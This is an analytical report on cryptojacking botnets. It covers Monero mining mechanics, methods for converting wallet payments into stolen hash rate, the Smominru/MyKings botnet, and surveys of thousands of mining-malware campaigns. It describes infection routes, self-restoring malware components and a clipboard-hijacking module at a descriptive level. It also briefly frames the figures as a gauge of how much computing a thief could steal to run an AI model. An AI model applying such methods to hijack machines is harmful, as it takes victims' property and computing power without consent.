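# Cryptojacking Botnets as Evidence on Stealing Computing Power at Scale

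## What mining malware steals and how the theft is measured

Cryptojacking is using other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency without their consent. The thief either breaks into a machine and installs mining software, or plants a script in a web page so that visitors' browsers mine while the page stays open. The thief collects the coins while the owner pays for the electricity. *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, 2019) traces the practice to the launch of Bitcoin in 2009. It grew rapidly after 2014, when currencies appeared that an ordinary processor could mine at a profit. Thieves came to favour one of these, Monero (XMR).

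Hijacked machines often form a botnet, a set of computers that take instructions or software from one operator. Botnets also send spam and flood websites with traffic, but it is hard to tell how much computing the operator gets from those uses. Mining is easier to measure because miners earn coins in proportion to the work done and outsiders can see many of the payments. Someone who knows where the coins went can therefore work out the computing power that earned them. No other kind of stolen computing has left such good measurements, so they are the obvious starting point for estimating how much sustained computation a thief could gather on other people's machines, whether for mining or for a heavier job such as running an AI model.

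### How mining works

A cryptocurrency keeps its transactions in a public chain of blocks, and miners compete to add the next block. A miner takes a summary of the new transactions and a pointer to the previous block, attaches an arbitrary number (the nonce), and puts the result through a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random. If that number falls below a target, the miner can add the block and receives newly issued coins. If it doesn't, the miner changes the nonce and tries again. Anyone else can check a winning answer by computing a single hash.

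*Digging into Browser-based Crypto Mining* (Rüth, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2018) gives the rule for Monero: the hash, multiplied by a number that miners call the difficulty, must be less than 2^256. A hash is equally likely to be any value between zero and 2^256, so each attempt succeeds with probability 1/difficulty, and finding a block takes an average number of hashes equal to the difficulty. Monero's documentation gives a target of one block every two minutes, or 720 a day, and the software adjusts the difficulty after every block to maintain that rate. When more machines join, the difficulty rises and the daily output of coins stays the same.

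The measure of mining work is the hash rate, the number of attempts per second (H/s), with MH/s for millions and GH/s for billions.

Mining is convenient for a thief because each attempt is independent. A failed hash doesn't indicate which nonce to try next, so a thousand machines can work through separate ranges of nonces without exchanging results, and together they will find blocks a thousand times as often as one machine would. If half of them disappear, the rest carry on at the same speed. Hijacked machines are slow, scattered and liable to disappear, but for mining this matters little beyond the lost attempts.

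A small miner working alone might wait months or years to find a block. Most miners therefore join a mining pool, a service that combines many people's work and pays each wallet address (the identifier to which the coins go) according to its share. To measure the shares, the pool sets each miner a much easier target than the network's and counts the solutions they submit as proof of work done. *Web-based Cryptojacking in the Wild* (Musch, Wressnegger and colleagues, 2018) describes a pool target that one hash in 256 meets, so the pool credits the miner with 256 hashes for each one submitted. The pool has to check only a small fraction of the work, and miners can't claim hashes they didn't compute. Occasionally a submitted solution also meets the network's target, and the pool then divides the reward for that block.

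Researchers can also use mining pools to measure the theft. For the thief to get paid, the malware has to send the pool an identifier, usually the thief's wallet address. A researcher who extracts that address from the malware can look up the payments made to it at any pool that publishes them.

### Why thieves moved from Bitcoin to Monero

Bitcoin mining depends on raw calculating speed, and specialised hardware is far faster at it than ordinary processors. In a talk on their study, Musch and colleagues put one graphics card at about 30 ordinary processors, and one ASIC (a chip that does a single job, here Bitcoin hashing) at about 400 graphics cards. A thief would therefore need a botnet of some 12,000 processors to match one ASIC, which anyone can buy. Once the mining difficulty had risen to suit these chips, ordinary machines earned next to nothing. Trail of Bits' *State of the Art Proof-of-Work*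 (2019) describes the large mining farms that resulted, with a handful of owners controlling much of Bitcoin's hash rate. When Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil queried Bitcoin pools for the addresses they had found in malware, they found earnings of less than 5,000 dollars.

Monero's designers wanted ordinary processors to stay competitive at mining. Their first algorithm, CryptoNight, constantly reads and writes within a 2-megabyte block of memory, so memory speed limits how fast it runs, and common processors have about that much fast memory built in. Monero also hides who pays whom, which appeals to criminals.

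CryptoNight resisted specialised chips (ASICs) only for a while. When Monero's developers altered the algorithm in April 2018, the network's hash rate fell from just over 1 GH/s to a low of about 157 MH/s (CryptoGlobe, 2018). Many observers concluded that ASICs had been quietly mining Monero and that the change had stopped them working, though some of the drop may have come from miners who were slow to update their software. The developers altered CryptoNight again in October 2018 and March 2019. On 30 November 2019 they replaced it with RandomX, which makes the processor run randomly generated programs and needs more than 2 gigabytes of memory to mine efficiently.

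A CryptoNight hash and a RandomX hash are different amounts of work. The RandomX project measured the same processors under both, using the last version of CryptoNight:

| Processor | CryptoNight (H/s) | RandomX (H/s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Core i9-9900K | 660 | 5,770 | 8.7 |
| AMD Ryzen 7 1700 | 520 | 4,100 | 7.9 |
| Intel Core i7-8550U | 200 | 1,700 | 8.5 |
| Intel Core i3-3220 | 42 | 510 | 12.1 |

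A botnet with a reported hash rate eight times that of one from 2018 may have no more processors. No fixed factor converts one rate to the other, because the ratio varies with the chip. The problem may well recur, because *RandomX v2 testing*, by SChernykh, describes a successor to RandomX whose hashes each take about one and a half times as much work.

### Installed miners and browser scripts

Installed miners run on the victim's machine like any other malware. They restart after a reboot, can use the graphics card as well as the processor, and keep running until someone removes them. Because they control the machine, they can also interfere with attempts to detect them from it.

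A browser mining script runs only while the visitor is on the web page, and it is slower than installed malware. Rüth and colleagues got 20 H/s from a 2013 laptop mining in Chrome. But the thief needs access only to a busy website, not to visitors' computers, and can take a little computing power from each visitor. RandomX put an end to this for Monero. Its developers say mining in a web page is infeasible because of the memory it needs and because browsers lack some of the required arithmetic operations. *CryptoGuard (2025)*, a paper on detecting miners on Linux cloud servers, treats installed miners in the cloud as the greater danger now.

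### From coins to hash rate

Every hash has the same chance of winning. A miner who does 1% of the network's hashing will therefore, over time, collect 1% of the coins, and the reasoning also runs in reverse:

**Stolen hash rate = (coins earned per day ÷ coins issued per day) × network hash rate**

The number of Monero coins issued per day is 720 times the block reward. Monero has paid 0.6 XMR per block since 2022, which makes 432 XMR a day. Judging by the monthly coins and blocks in Rüth and colleagues' data, the reward in mid-2018 was about 4.5 XMR, which makes a little over 3,200 XMR a day.

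The network hash rate is itself an inference, because nobody can put a meter on every miner in the world. It comes from the difficulty. In the spring of 2018 Rüth and colleagues found a median difficulty of 55.4 billion; at one block every 120 seconds, the network must have been computing about 462 million hashes per second. They then applied the same logic to Coinhive, at that time the main service for mining in web browsers. Coinhive found about 8.5 of the 720 blocks each day. That is 1.18%, and 1.18% of 462 MH/s is about 5.5 MH/s. (They counted blocks where the formula counts coins, which comes to the same thing so long as the reward per block holds steady.)

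One XMR represents difficulty ÷ block reward hashes. That was roughly 12 billion hashes in the spring of 2018 and about 1.16 trillion in an undated but more recent snapshot on MiningBoard's dashboard, *Monero Block Reward Schedule*, which lists a difficulty of about 698 billion. The Core i7-8550U, a laptop chip in the table, would have needed about two years of non-stop mining to earn one XMR in 2018 and would need about 22 years at the later difficulty. The two-year estimate is approximate because the benchmark used a slightly later version of CryptoNight. A total in coins is therefore a poor measure of computing power unless the mining dates are known.

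Estimating a botnet's size from its income requires fairly exact dates, because the network's hash rate can change suddenly. CryptoGlobe (2019) cited a drop from 1.3 GH/s to 210 MH/s after the change of March 2019. A botnet that kept hashing at the same speed would then have earned about six times as much, and an analyst who combined the new income with the old network hash rate would have overestimated its number of machines by the same factor.

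Researchers still estimate hash rate from results in this way, even for pools that operate openly. *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero (2025)* studies Qubic, a pool that had claimed a 51% share of Monero mining. The pool's physical hash rate was hard to measure or reconstruct afterwards, so the study estimated it from the pool's share of blocks. That share averaged 23.38%, with a few short periods near or above 50%.

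The formula misses stolen computing power that earned the thief nothing, because it leaves no trace in the thief's wallet. Some mining programs spend a few percent of their time mining for their developer. And after the mining algorithm changes, an infected machine with an outdated miner keeps its processor busy producing hashes that no pool will accept.

### From hash rate to machines

A figure in MH/s means little to most people, so the next step is to turn it into computers:

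**Machine-equivalents = stolen hash rate ÷ hash rate of a stated reference machine**

Dividing the total hash rate by that of a reference machine gives the number of such machines, running full time, that would do the same work. The reference rate has to be reported with the result because it makes a large difference. For Coinhive, Rüth and colleagues assumed that a browser manages 20 to 100 H/s, which gave them 292,000 to 58,000 constantly mining users, a fivefold range due to the assumption alone. (Their 5.5 MH/s gives 275,000 and 55,000, so they seem to have divided a slightly higher figure.) The reference machine must also run the same algorithm as the botnet.

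Reports about botnets usually give the nominal size, meaning the number of infected hosts counted. *Lattice (2026)*, a design paper for a new cryptocurrency, cites an estimate of more than 500,000 machines for Smominru, a botnet of Windows servers. There are several reasons to doubt that all these machines were running at full capacity.

The count of infected machines usually builds up over weeks, during which owners switch off or clean some machines and the thief infects others. If 100,000 different machines appear over a month but each mines for only three days, about 10,000 are mining at any moment. Counting internet addresses instead of machines can inflate the total further, since a home connection may get a new address every few days and be counted several times. It can also make the total too low, because a whole office may share one address, and some thieves route all their machines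 through a proxy, so they appear to the pool as a single miner.

Mining speed also depends on the processor. The RandomX project's table lists the Core i3-3220 at 42 H/s under CryptoNight and the i9-9900K at 660, and computers that miss security updates are more likely to resemble the i3. Many miners are set to use only part of the processor so that nobody notices, and the owner's programs also use some of it. A machine that one thief could break into is open to others, whose miners will compete for the same processor. Musch and colleagues found a similar overlap in browser mining, where some websites mined several currencies at once, probably after separate infections.

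These losses multiply, so if the 10,000 machines at work in the example above each run at half capacity, and each has an i3-3220 instead of the reference i7-8550U, the nominal 100,000 machines provide the computing power of about 1,050 reference machines. The inputs are invented, but none is outlandish. A botnet of well-kept servers would do far better.

### Three hundred machines for four hours

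*How Profitable is Crypto-Mining Malware?* (Heinemeyer, 2018) describes an infection at the small end of the scale. In the spring of 2018, a machine at a customer of Darktrace, the security company where Heinemeyer worked, caught a Monero miner, which then copied itself across the internal network to 300 machines. The security team noticed within minutes and had a clean-up script running within three hours of the first alert. The miners ran for about four hours.

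Heinemeyer assumed the machines' speed rather than measuring it. His deliberately low estimate was two processor cores per machine at 20 H/s each, or 40 H/s per machine, which is close to the speed of the old Core i3.

- 300 machines × 40 H/s = 12,000 H/s
- 12,000 H/s × 14,400 seconds = 172.8 million hashes

The infection happened in March 2018, before Monero changed its algorithm that April. The whole network then ran at just over 1 GH/s, and the 300 machines supplied about 0.0012% of that. A block took about 120 billion hashes, so the 300 machines did about one seven-hundredth of the work for a block in four hours. A thief mining alone with these machines would have waited about 116 days on average for the first payment.

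Heinemeyer estimated that the thief earned $15.85 a day, or $2.64 over the four hours, and even that looks too high. At his price of $202.43 per XMR, $15.85 is about 0.078 XMR, which 12,000 H/s would earn in a day only if the whole network ran at roughly 500 MH/s. His online calculator probably used the lower network hash rate that followed the April change. With the network at 1 GH/s, the thief would have earned about half as much.

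The hash rate Heinemeyer estimated is equivalent to 300 machines of the speed he assumed, because he calculated it by multiplying 300 machines by that speed. It is equivalent to about 60 machines with an i7-8550U running at 200 H/s, or about 10 when averaged over a full day, since the miners ran for only a sixth of the day. He had no wallet to check the estimate against. Many published figures for botnets are calculated the same way, so they can't serve as independent evidence of how productive the machines were.

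### What wallet data miss

Estimates based on payments are better, but they cover only visible payments. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, who did this on the largest scale, found 4,980 email addresses in malware that mined at one pool, minergate. Minergate doesn't publish its payments, so they could not count any of the money paid to those addresses. Some thieves also run private pools, which are hard to detect. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil saw few of these in their samples, though users of underground forums recommend them. Proxies distort payment estimates less than they distort counts of machines, because the coins still arrive at the wallet.

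Undiscovered wallets are probably the bigger gap. A wallet enters the data only if somebody obtained a copy of the malware, recognised it as malware and extracted the address. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil generally counted a file only if at least ten antivirus products flagged it, which excludes legitimate mining software but also misses the thieves who are best at hiding. They call their totals an under-approximation. A smaller error can inflate the totals, since a thief may also mine into the same wallet with his own computers. Researchers usually can't identify the wallet behind a browser script, because the script contains only an account key issued by the mining service.

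Nobody has a good independent check on how much is missing. Krawiec-Thayer, in *Opportunistic investigation of Monero miners during April 2018 network update*, wrote that 77% of Monero's hash rate had no known origin and that the scale of botnet mining was "entirely uncharted". *Lattice* asserts that botnets have never exceeded about 2–5% of the network. That may be right, but it is hard to see how anyone could establish that maximum, since wallet data provide only a minimum.

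The last difficulty is dating the thief's earnings and sales. Outsiders don't know when he sold the coins, or whether he did, and the price swings widely. Rüth and colleagues noted that Monero fell from 400 dollars at the start of 2018 to 120 by the time they wrote later that year. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil used the exchange rate on the day of each payment where they had it and an average of 54 dollars where they didn't, and they preferred to report in XMR. Estimating computing power doesn't require the dollar price, only the number of coins and when the thief earned them. But some pools show a wallet's lifetime total and list individual payments only for the past week or month.

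## Smominru, a botnet of Windows servers

Smominru is a botnet of Windows machines, most of them probably servers, whose operators have used it to mine Monero since at least 2017. In January 2018 researchers counted its hosts and looked up its wallets at about the same time, so we can calculate how much each machine mined on average. The half a million machines they counted did about as much work as 70,000 ordinary computers running full time, and quite possibly less.

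### One botnet under several names

*MyKings*, a technical paper by Szappanos that the security company Sophos published at the end of 2019, dates the earliest activity to 2016 and treats MyKings, DarkCloud and Smominru as names for the same botnet. Szappanos also found that it shared code and servers with an older campaign called Photominer. Proofpoint, another security company, had followed the miner since May 2017 and also knew it as Ismo when it published *Smominru Monero mining botnet making millions for operators*. *The Massive Propagation Of The Smominru Botnet* (Harpaz, 2019) lists Hexmen and MyKings as variants that Harpaz's company, Guardicore, had tracked since 2017.

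Analysts group these names together because the malware shares code, servers and wallets. Nobody has publicly identified the operators, and the grouping could be wrong in places. Avast's *The King is Dead, Long Live MyKings! (Part 1 of 2)*, from October 2021, notes that some of the scripts delete other versions of the same malware, and that Guardicore had considered whether a rival copycat was at work. Comparisons of figures from different years therefore assume that analysts were measuring roughly the same botnet.

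The malware got into machines mainly by guessing weak passwords on database and remote-access services or by using EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing that was allegedly developed by the US National Security Agency. It then tried to spread to other machines on the same network. Both methods are more likely to work on neglected machines, which tend to be old and therefore yield less computing power.

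### Half a million hosts and 24 coins a day

Proofpoint set up a sinkhole with help from two volunteer security groups, abuse.ch and the ShadowServer Foundation. A sinkhole is a server to which defenders redirect a botnet's traffic to count its hosts or cut them off. Proofpoint counted more than 526,000 infected Windows hosts, with the largest numbers in Russia, India and Taiwan. By then the operators had mined about 8,900 XMR, worth between $2.8 million and $3.6 million at that week's prices, and were adding roughly 24 XMR a day, or about $8,500.

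Proofpoint also published the wallet addresses with approximate dates. The operators mined 2,000 XMR into one wallet, starting some time before May 2017 and ending that September. They then switched to a second wallet, which had received about 6,800 XMR by 13 January 2018.

The second wallet's total is too high for a rate of 24 XMR a day. The operators used the wallet for at most 135 days, so they averaged at least about 50 XMR a day. If they opened it at the end of September rather than the beginning, the average was about 64.

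The most likely reason for the gap is that Monero became harder to mine. crypto.news' *Monero’s Scheduled Upgrade to Soon Reveal the Extent of ‘Secretive’ ASIC Mining* describes a massive rise in the network's hash rate towards the end of 2017, which many people blamed on specialised chips mining in secret. If the network averaged about 480 MH/s over the autumn and had reached 1 GH/s by late January, Smominru's income would have fallen from 50 XMR a day to 24 even if the botnet lost no hosts. None of these accounts gives a dated series of hash rates that would settle the question, but 480 MH/s is plausible for a network without the suspected chips. Rüth and colleagues put the hash rate at 462 MH/s for the spring of 2018, after a change of algorithm had probably driven the chips off the network.

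The drop has other possible explanations. Mining 8,900 XMR at 24 XMR a day takes 371 days, so Proofpoint's daily figure may be an average over the botnet's whole known life rather than a reading from January. The operators also lost control of some hosts that month, perhaps a third of them. But losing a third would cut 50 XMR a day to about 33, so this would explain only part of the drop, even if the 24 XMR figure dates from after the loss.

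### From coins to machines

The conversion needs Monero's block reward and total hash rate at the time. A specification sheet from Monero (2017) gives a reward of about 6 XMR per two-minute block in December 2017, or about 4,320 XMR a day across all miners. The hash rate is less certain. CryptoGlobe's *Monero's Hashrate Drops Over 80% After ASIC Resisting Hard Fork* (2018) reports a little over 1 GH/s before the algorithm change of April 2018. The January figure was probably somewhat lower, so using 1 GH/s is more likely to overstate the stolen computing power than understate it.

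| | At 24 XMR a day | At 50 XMR a day |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all coins issued | 0.56% | 1.16% |
| Hash rate, with the network at 1 GH/s | 5.6 MH/s | 11.6 MH/s |
| Hash rate per listed host | 10.6 H/s | 22 H/s |
| Equivalent machines at 42 H/s (old Core i3) | 132,000 | 276,000 |
| Equivalent machines at 80 H/s (website visitor's computer) | 69,000 | 145,000 |
| Equivalent machines at 200 H/s (Core i7 laptop) | 28,000 | 58,000 |

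The 80 H/s figure comes from Musch and colleagues, who used it as the speed of a visitor's computer mining in a browser when they estimated what websites earned. An installed miner would run faster on the same computer, so the true number of equivalent machines of that kind is lower. The other two speeds come from the RandomX project's benchmarks.

The right-hand column is best read as an upper limit. The operators earned their 50 XMR a day during the autumn, when the Monero network was almost certainly smaller than 1 GH/s. With the network at 480 MH/s, earning 50 XMR a day would take 5.6 MH/s, the same as earning 24 XMR a day at 1 GH/s. If Proofpoint's 24 XMR is an average over all of 2017, even 5.6 MH/s is too high.

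Smominru mined at 5.6 MH/s, almost the same rate as the browser-mining service Coinhive, which ran at about 5.5 MH/s a few months later on the spare capacity of web visitors' computers. That is much less computing power than a list of half a million servers suggests.

### Why each host did so little work

An average of 10.6 H/s is about half of what one processor core could do, if a core manages the 20 H/s that Heinemeyer assumed for Darktrace's customer. This could have several explanations, and the best evidence for testing them comes from the attackers' records. Guardicore gained access to one of the operators' main servers, which held a description of each victim, including its operating system and processor load. Harpaz analysed these records for August 2019, when the malware infected 90,000 machines. The test is indirect because the records date from a year and a half after the sinkhole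 count.

The machines were slow, and most had between one and four cores. Harpaz found just over 200 with more than eight cores, including one with 32. Even if all of them had 32 cores, they would have added about 6,400 to a total of at least 90,000, so a few powerful servers can't have made up for the rest. About 85% of the infections were on Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008, which suggests that the hardware was old as well as the software.

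If the 2018 hosts were similar, each could have managed 20 to 80 H/s at full speed, and all 526,000 together 10.5 to 42 MH/s. Slow processors would explain why the hosts didn't reach the 200 H/s of a newer laptop. But the botnet's 5.6 MH/s was only 13% to 53% of what even these slow machines could do, so something other than processor speed would account for the loss of about half to seven eighths of their capacity.

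Part of the loss must come from turnover. The records show 4,700 infections a day. In a botnet of steady size, the number of hosts equals daily arrivals multiplied by the average stay in days. Szappanos counted about 45,000 hosts a few months later, which implies an average stay of just under ten days. If this is roughly right, only about half of the 90,000 machines infected in August were in the botnet at any one time. The estimate is crude because Szappanos's count is a list of addresses that probably built up over time, in which case the average stay was shorter. Also, 4,700 a day for 31 days would make 146,000 infections, not 90,000, so either the records cover about 19 days or the daily rate includes machines that were infected more than once.

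Proofpoint doesn't say how long its sinkhole ran before it had counted 526,000 hosts, so turnover may have inflated that count too, perhaps to twice the number of hosts in the botnet at any one time.

A quarter of the victims in Harpaz's data were reinfected, which she takes as a sign that owners had removed the malware without fixing the weakness that let it in. Reinfection lowers the yield per listed host, because a machine stays on the list while it is clean. But only a quarter of the machines were affected, so the lost days can't account for much of the shortfall. Reinfection mostly helped the operators, who got these machines back with no new effort.

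Some infected machines didn't mine at all. One of the miners that Szappanos examined shuts down if the machine has fewer than two processors. This check isn't in the public program from which the operators built the miner, and he thinks they added it to skip machines with too little power. Harpaz's range of one to four cores suggests that some hosts fell below the limit, although it isn't clear that the miners of January 2018 already had it. Other hosts were infected long before they began mining. *How Darktrace Triumphed Over MyKings Botnet* (Aturaka, 2023) describes a server at an educational institution that showed signs of infection from 6 March 2023 and was contacting the operators' servers within days, but didn't start mining until 27 May. During those 82 days, a sinkhole could have counted this server although it wasn't mining. This is only one machine, five years later, but it shows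 why the number of hosts that contact the operators can differ greatly from the number that mine.

Rival groups probably also used some of the infected machines' processor time. By 2019 the malware was deleting other groups' miners, disabling their passwords and blocking the connections they might use to return. Harpaz says the operators were putting much more effort into this than in previous versions, so in early 2018 more of the hosts were probably running another group's miner alongside Smominru's. Nobody has measured how much processor time the rivals used.

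Little evidence suggests that the operators limited their mining to avoid notice. Proofpoint expected infected servers to run "much closer to capacity", and none of these accounts mentions a cap on the miner's processor use.

Finally, the income figure may be too low because researchers missed some wallets. The three that Proofpoint lists were used one after another, which suggests a single stream of coins. But Avast later traced a different Monero address, known from Photominer, to miners it links to the same group. Missing wallets would have had to receive almost as much as the known ones to raise the yield to even one full core per host.

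Slow processors and turnover are the best supported of these explanations. Together they could lower the expected total to about the observed one if most hosts had only one or two cores. The size of any further adjustment for hosts that never mined is a guess.

Graphics cards can do far more calculation than processors of the same age. The operators distributed a miner that could use these cards, along with the extra files that Nvidia's cards require. But the half million machines averaged only 10.6 H/s each, so there can't have been many useful cards among them.

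### The pool's ban and the recovery

Proofpoint asked the mining pool MineXMR to ban the operators' wallet, and the pool did so several days after the sinkhole operation began. The operators registered new domains and kept mining at the same pool with a new wallet. Proofpoint's dates for the two wallets leave a gap of about a day.

The hash rate recovered to two thirds of its earlier level, and Proofpoint thought the operators might have lost control of the other third of the botnet. On the figures above, that would have left them with about 3.7 MH/s and 16 XMR a day, a loss of around $2,800 a day. The sinkhole probably caused more of this loss than the ban did, because a host could get the new wallet address from the operators' servers within hours unless its traffic went to the sinkhole.

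Szappanos found that pools kept suspending the botnet's wallets and the operators kept replacing them. One suspended wallet had received 1,077 XMR by the end of July 2019, worth about $83,000 at the time. Another was still collecting coins through a different server after its suspension and had reached about 200 XMR.

The malware was also hard to remove completely. Several of its components could each download the others, so any one that survived could restore the full set, and the most common component checked for updates every two hours. Botnet operators often use hijacked machines as servers, but by the summer of 2019 Smominru's operators had more than 20 servers of their own, most of them in the United States. Harpaz reported these to the hosting companies. None replied, though some of the malicious files disappeared.

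### Forty-five thousand hosts at the end of 2019

Szappanos based his figure of about 45,000 hosts on roughly 43,900 public internet addresses. He left out another 11,000 machines with private addresses because he couldn't be sure of counting each one only once. A report from the beginning of 2019 had listed 35,984 public addresses, so the botnet seems to have grown a little over the year. He estimated that the botnet earned nearly 5 XMR a day, or about $300.

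In January 2018 the operators had been making about $8,500 a day, 28 times as much as at the end of 2019. Most of the difference has nothing to do with the botnet's computing power. The price of Monero fell from about $354 to about $60, which accounts for a factor of nearly six. The operators also received fewer coins, 5 a day instead of 24, partly because the block reward was shrinking. The reward was about 6 XMR in December 2017 and was due to reach 0.6 XMR in May 2022. If it fell by the same percentage every month, it was about 2.1 XMR at the end of 2019. (The same assumption gives 4.6 XMR for mid-2018, close to the 4.5 XMR implied by Rüth and colleagues' data.) At 2.1 XMR a block, all miners together earned about 1,500 XMR a day, and Smominru's 5 XMR was 0.33% of the total, compared with 0.56% in January 2018.

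The botnet's share of Monero mining fell by about 40%, while the number of hosts reported for it fell by 91%. One reason the share fell less is that the rest of the network had changed, since Monero's developers had repeatedly altered the algorithm to shut out specialised chips. After the change of March 2019, the network's hash rate fell to a low of 210 MH/s. At that rate, 0.33% of the network would be 0.7 MH/s, or 15 H/s for each of the 45,000 hosts. The figure would be higher if the network had recovered by the end of the year, and it can't apply after 30 November, when Monero moved to RandomX and a hash became a different amount of work. Still, 15 H/s is close to the 10.6 H/s of January 2018, so the low hash rate per listed machine was probably not peculiar to one sinkhole count.

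### Clipboard theft and mining income

Szappanos also described a malware module that steals coins victims already own. Cryptocurrency addresses are long strings of random-looking characters, so people copy and paste them. The module checks the clipboard every 600 milliseconds and replaces anything formatted like an address with one belonging to the thief. A victim who doesn't compare the two strings sends the payment to the thief. Szappanos wrote that the thief's addresses were either unused or had "never received more than a few dollars".

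Two years later Avast reached a very different result, after collecting more than 6,700 samples and extracting over 1,300 addresses from them, compared with the 49 Sophos had published. Avast found that more than $24.7 million had passed through the Bitcoin, Ethereum and Dogecoin addresses. It expects the real total to be higher because the malware can recognise more than 20 currencies.

The longer list of addresses and the two extra years explain some of the disagreement. One Ethereum address is in both studies. Avast found comments on it from people who believed they had sent money there by mistake and wanted it back, so either payments picked up after Szappanos looked or he missed some.

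Avast warns that not all of the $24.7 million necessarily comes from MyKings. It links the clipboard module to the botnet by a shared Monero address, a shared download server and two almost identical scripts, but a copycat could have produced at least the scripts. Avast also believes that miners earned part of the money, because miners and the clipboard module used the same wallet addresses. The Record's *A malware botnet has made more than $24.7 million since 2019* reports that Avast's two analysts attribute the vast majority to the clipboard module. This is plausible, because the shared address that Avast names is for Monero, which the total doesn't include, and mining Bitcoin on ordinary processors earns next to nothing.

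The dollar value is also misleading. The Record lists 132 bitcoins, 2,158 ether and 44.6 million dogecoins. Dividing the dollars by the coins gives about $50,100 per bitcoin and 24 cents per dogecoin, so Avast seems to have valued everything at October 2021 prices, regardless of when the coins arrived. Dogecoins make up 43% of the total, and if the thieves sold them at a tenth of that price, they received only a tenth of the value Avast assigned to them.

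Clipboard theft looks much more lucrative than mining. At $300 a day, mining brought in about $110,000 a year. If only a tenth of the $24.7 million came from this botnet's clipboard thefts, that would still equal 22 years of mining at that rate. Replacing an address takes almost no computing power, so a slow machine works as well as a fast one. But the theft requires someone to copy an address, which makes a home computer a better target than an unattended server. Since the beginning of 2020, Avast had blocked the module for more than 144,000 users of its antivirus software, most often in Russia, India and Pakistan. Some of these users may have had little connection to the servers that did the mining.

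### The latest reported activity

Aturaka's cases appear to be the most recent published. She writes that Darktrace had seen the botnet on many customers' networks since August 2022. The attacks she describes took place between March and August 2023, mainly on Windows servers, and still led to Monero mining. The victims included companies in entertainment, mining, health and transport.

Aturaka also reports more than 520,000 infections worldwide since 2016. This is probably Proofpoint's sinkhole count repeated from one report to the next, since the two numbers are so close, and it shouldn't be taken as the botnet's size in 2023. She gives no wallet total or hash rate, so we can't work out how much computing power the operators still had.

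## A count of 2,235 Monero campaigns

Smominru is one botnet and may not be typical. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil tried to measure all the Monero-mining malware they could find. By April 2019 they had traced about 741,000 XMR to 2,235 campaigns, ten of which had mined most of it.

### From malware files to campaigns

The researchers began with about 4.5 million files, collected between 2007 and 2019. Most of the miners came from VirusTotal, a service that runs uploaded files through many antivirus products, and from the security company Palo Alto Networks. The researchers kept a file if it was a program, enough antivirus products flagged it, and it showed signs of mining, such as contact with a known mining pool. That left about 1.02 million miners and 213,000 supporting files, such as programs that download a miner.

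Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil next looked for the identifier that each miner sends to its pool. Some files contain it in readable form. More often, they took it from the miner's start-up command or network traffic when the file was run in a sandbox (an isolated test machine). They extracted 16,050 different identifiers from 103,894 files.

One thief may use several wallets, so counting wallets would overstate the number of thieves. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil therefore linked files that paid the same wallet, came from the same server or downloading program, used the same proxy, or belonged to an operation that other researchers had already described. They counted each group of linked files as one campaign. They ignored links through the wallets that mining software uses to reward its developers, and through pay-per-install services, whose owners put other people's malware on hijacked machines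 for a fee. Either kind of link would have grouped unrelated thieves together. They found 11,387 campaigns across all currencies.

Finally, they queried all the main Monero pools about every Monero wallet. Because some pools list individual payments only briefly, they repeated the queries for ten months from July 2018, then added up the payments. They report 2,145 campaigns with payments in one passage and 2,235 in the results. The totals are for the 2,235 campaigns.

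### Ten campaigns with 60% of the coins

The 2,235 campaigns had mined 740,927 XMR, or 4.37% of the Monero then in circulation. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil valued this at about $58 million. The top ten campaigns mined 441,305 XMR, about 60% of the total, and the largest mined 163,756 XMR, or 22%. Fifteen campaigns mined more than 10,000 XMR each. The figures for the top ten imply that these fifteen mined between 66% and 74% of the total.

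At the other end, most campaigns earned very little. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil write that 99% of them earned less than 100 XMR, but their table, which is the better guide, puts 2,013 of the 2,235 in that bracket, or 90%. The published conference version contains the same mismatch. They may have divided by the campaigns in all currencies, although that would give 98%.

Starting a campaign cost little. On the underground forums that Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil searched, a Monero miner disguised to evade antivirus software cost $35 on average, and one service built custom miners for $13. A beginner could easily buy the software but still had to get it onto many machines and keep it there.

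The grouping method could distort these shares. Several thieves who used the same unknown pay-per-install service might appear as one large campaign, and a careful thief with unconnected wallets might appear as several small ones. But the split among individual wallets, which need no grouping, is almost as unequal. In a 2018 count by Palo Alto Networks' research team, the top ten of 2,341 wallets held 49% of the coins.

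The campaigns that mined the most coins didn't necessarily steal the most computing power, though. Five of the top ten began in 2014 or January 2015. Together they mined about 145,000 XMR, a fifth of the total, but the coins were worth only about $551,000 when the pools paid them out, less than 1% of the $58 million. The average price of under $4 per coin means they mined most of their coins while Monero was young, when each block paid more coins and probably fewer miners competed for it. Mining the same number of coins in 2018 would have taken far more computation.

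The number of malware files is an even worse guide to size. One campaign had about 12,000 files and didn't make the top ten, while another earned 23,300 XMR with only six known files. Those six may have infected many machines, or antivirus companies may have missed most of the campaign's files. If they did, they could also have missed other large campaigns entirely.

The fifteen largest campaigns had few techniques in common. Four hid the pool's address behind their own domain names, three used proxies, and two used known pay-per-install services. Each technique was more common among these campaigns than among small ones, but at least six of the fifteen used none of them. All fifteen started early, with seven beginning in 2014, two in 2015 and six in 2016. A campaign that began in 2018 had little time to catch up, so part of the inequality reflects age rather than skill or the number of machines.

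### Unit 42's earlier count

*The Rise of the Cryptocurrency Miners*, a 2018 report by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, includes a similar count. Unit 42 took 2,341 Monero wallets from the company's malware collection and looked them up at the main pools. The wallets had received 798,613 XMR, about 5% of the Monero in circulation. Only 1,278 of them, or 55%, had earned at least 0.01 XMR. The rest may have belonged to failed malware or to thieves who used other pools. Only 244 wallets had earned 100 XMR or more, and 16 had earned more than 10,000.

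Unit 42 valued the coins at $144 million, two and a half times the later study's $58 million. Nearly all of the gap comes from the exchange rate. Unit 42 multiplied every coin by $180, roughly the price at the time of writing, while Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil used the price on the day of payment where they knew it. Their average works out at $78, and at $180 their coins would have been worth $133 million. Both studies list one wallet that had received about 32,886 XMR. Unit 42 valued it at $5.9 million and Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil at $52,830. (Unit 42's conclusion gives a total of $175 million, which fits a price of about $220. Some of its other examples use that price too.)

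The coin totals are harder to reconcile. Unit 42 credited the richest wallet with 88,449 XMR, but the later study found only 82,985. A wallet's lifetime total can't fall, so either the later study missed payments at some pool or Unit 42 counted some twice.

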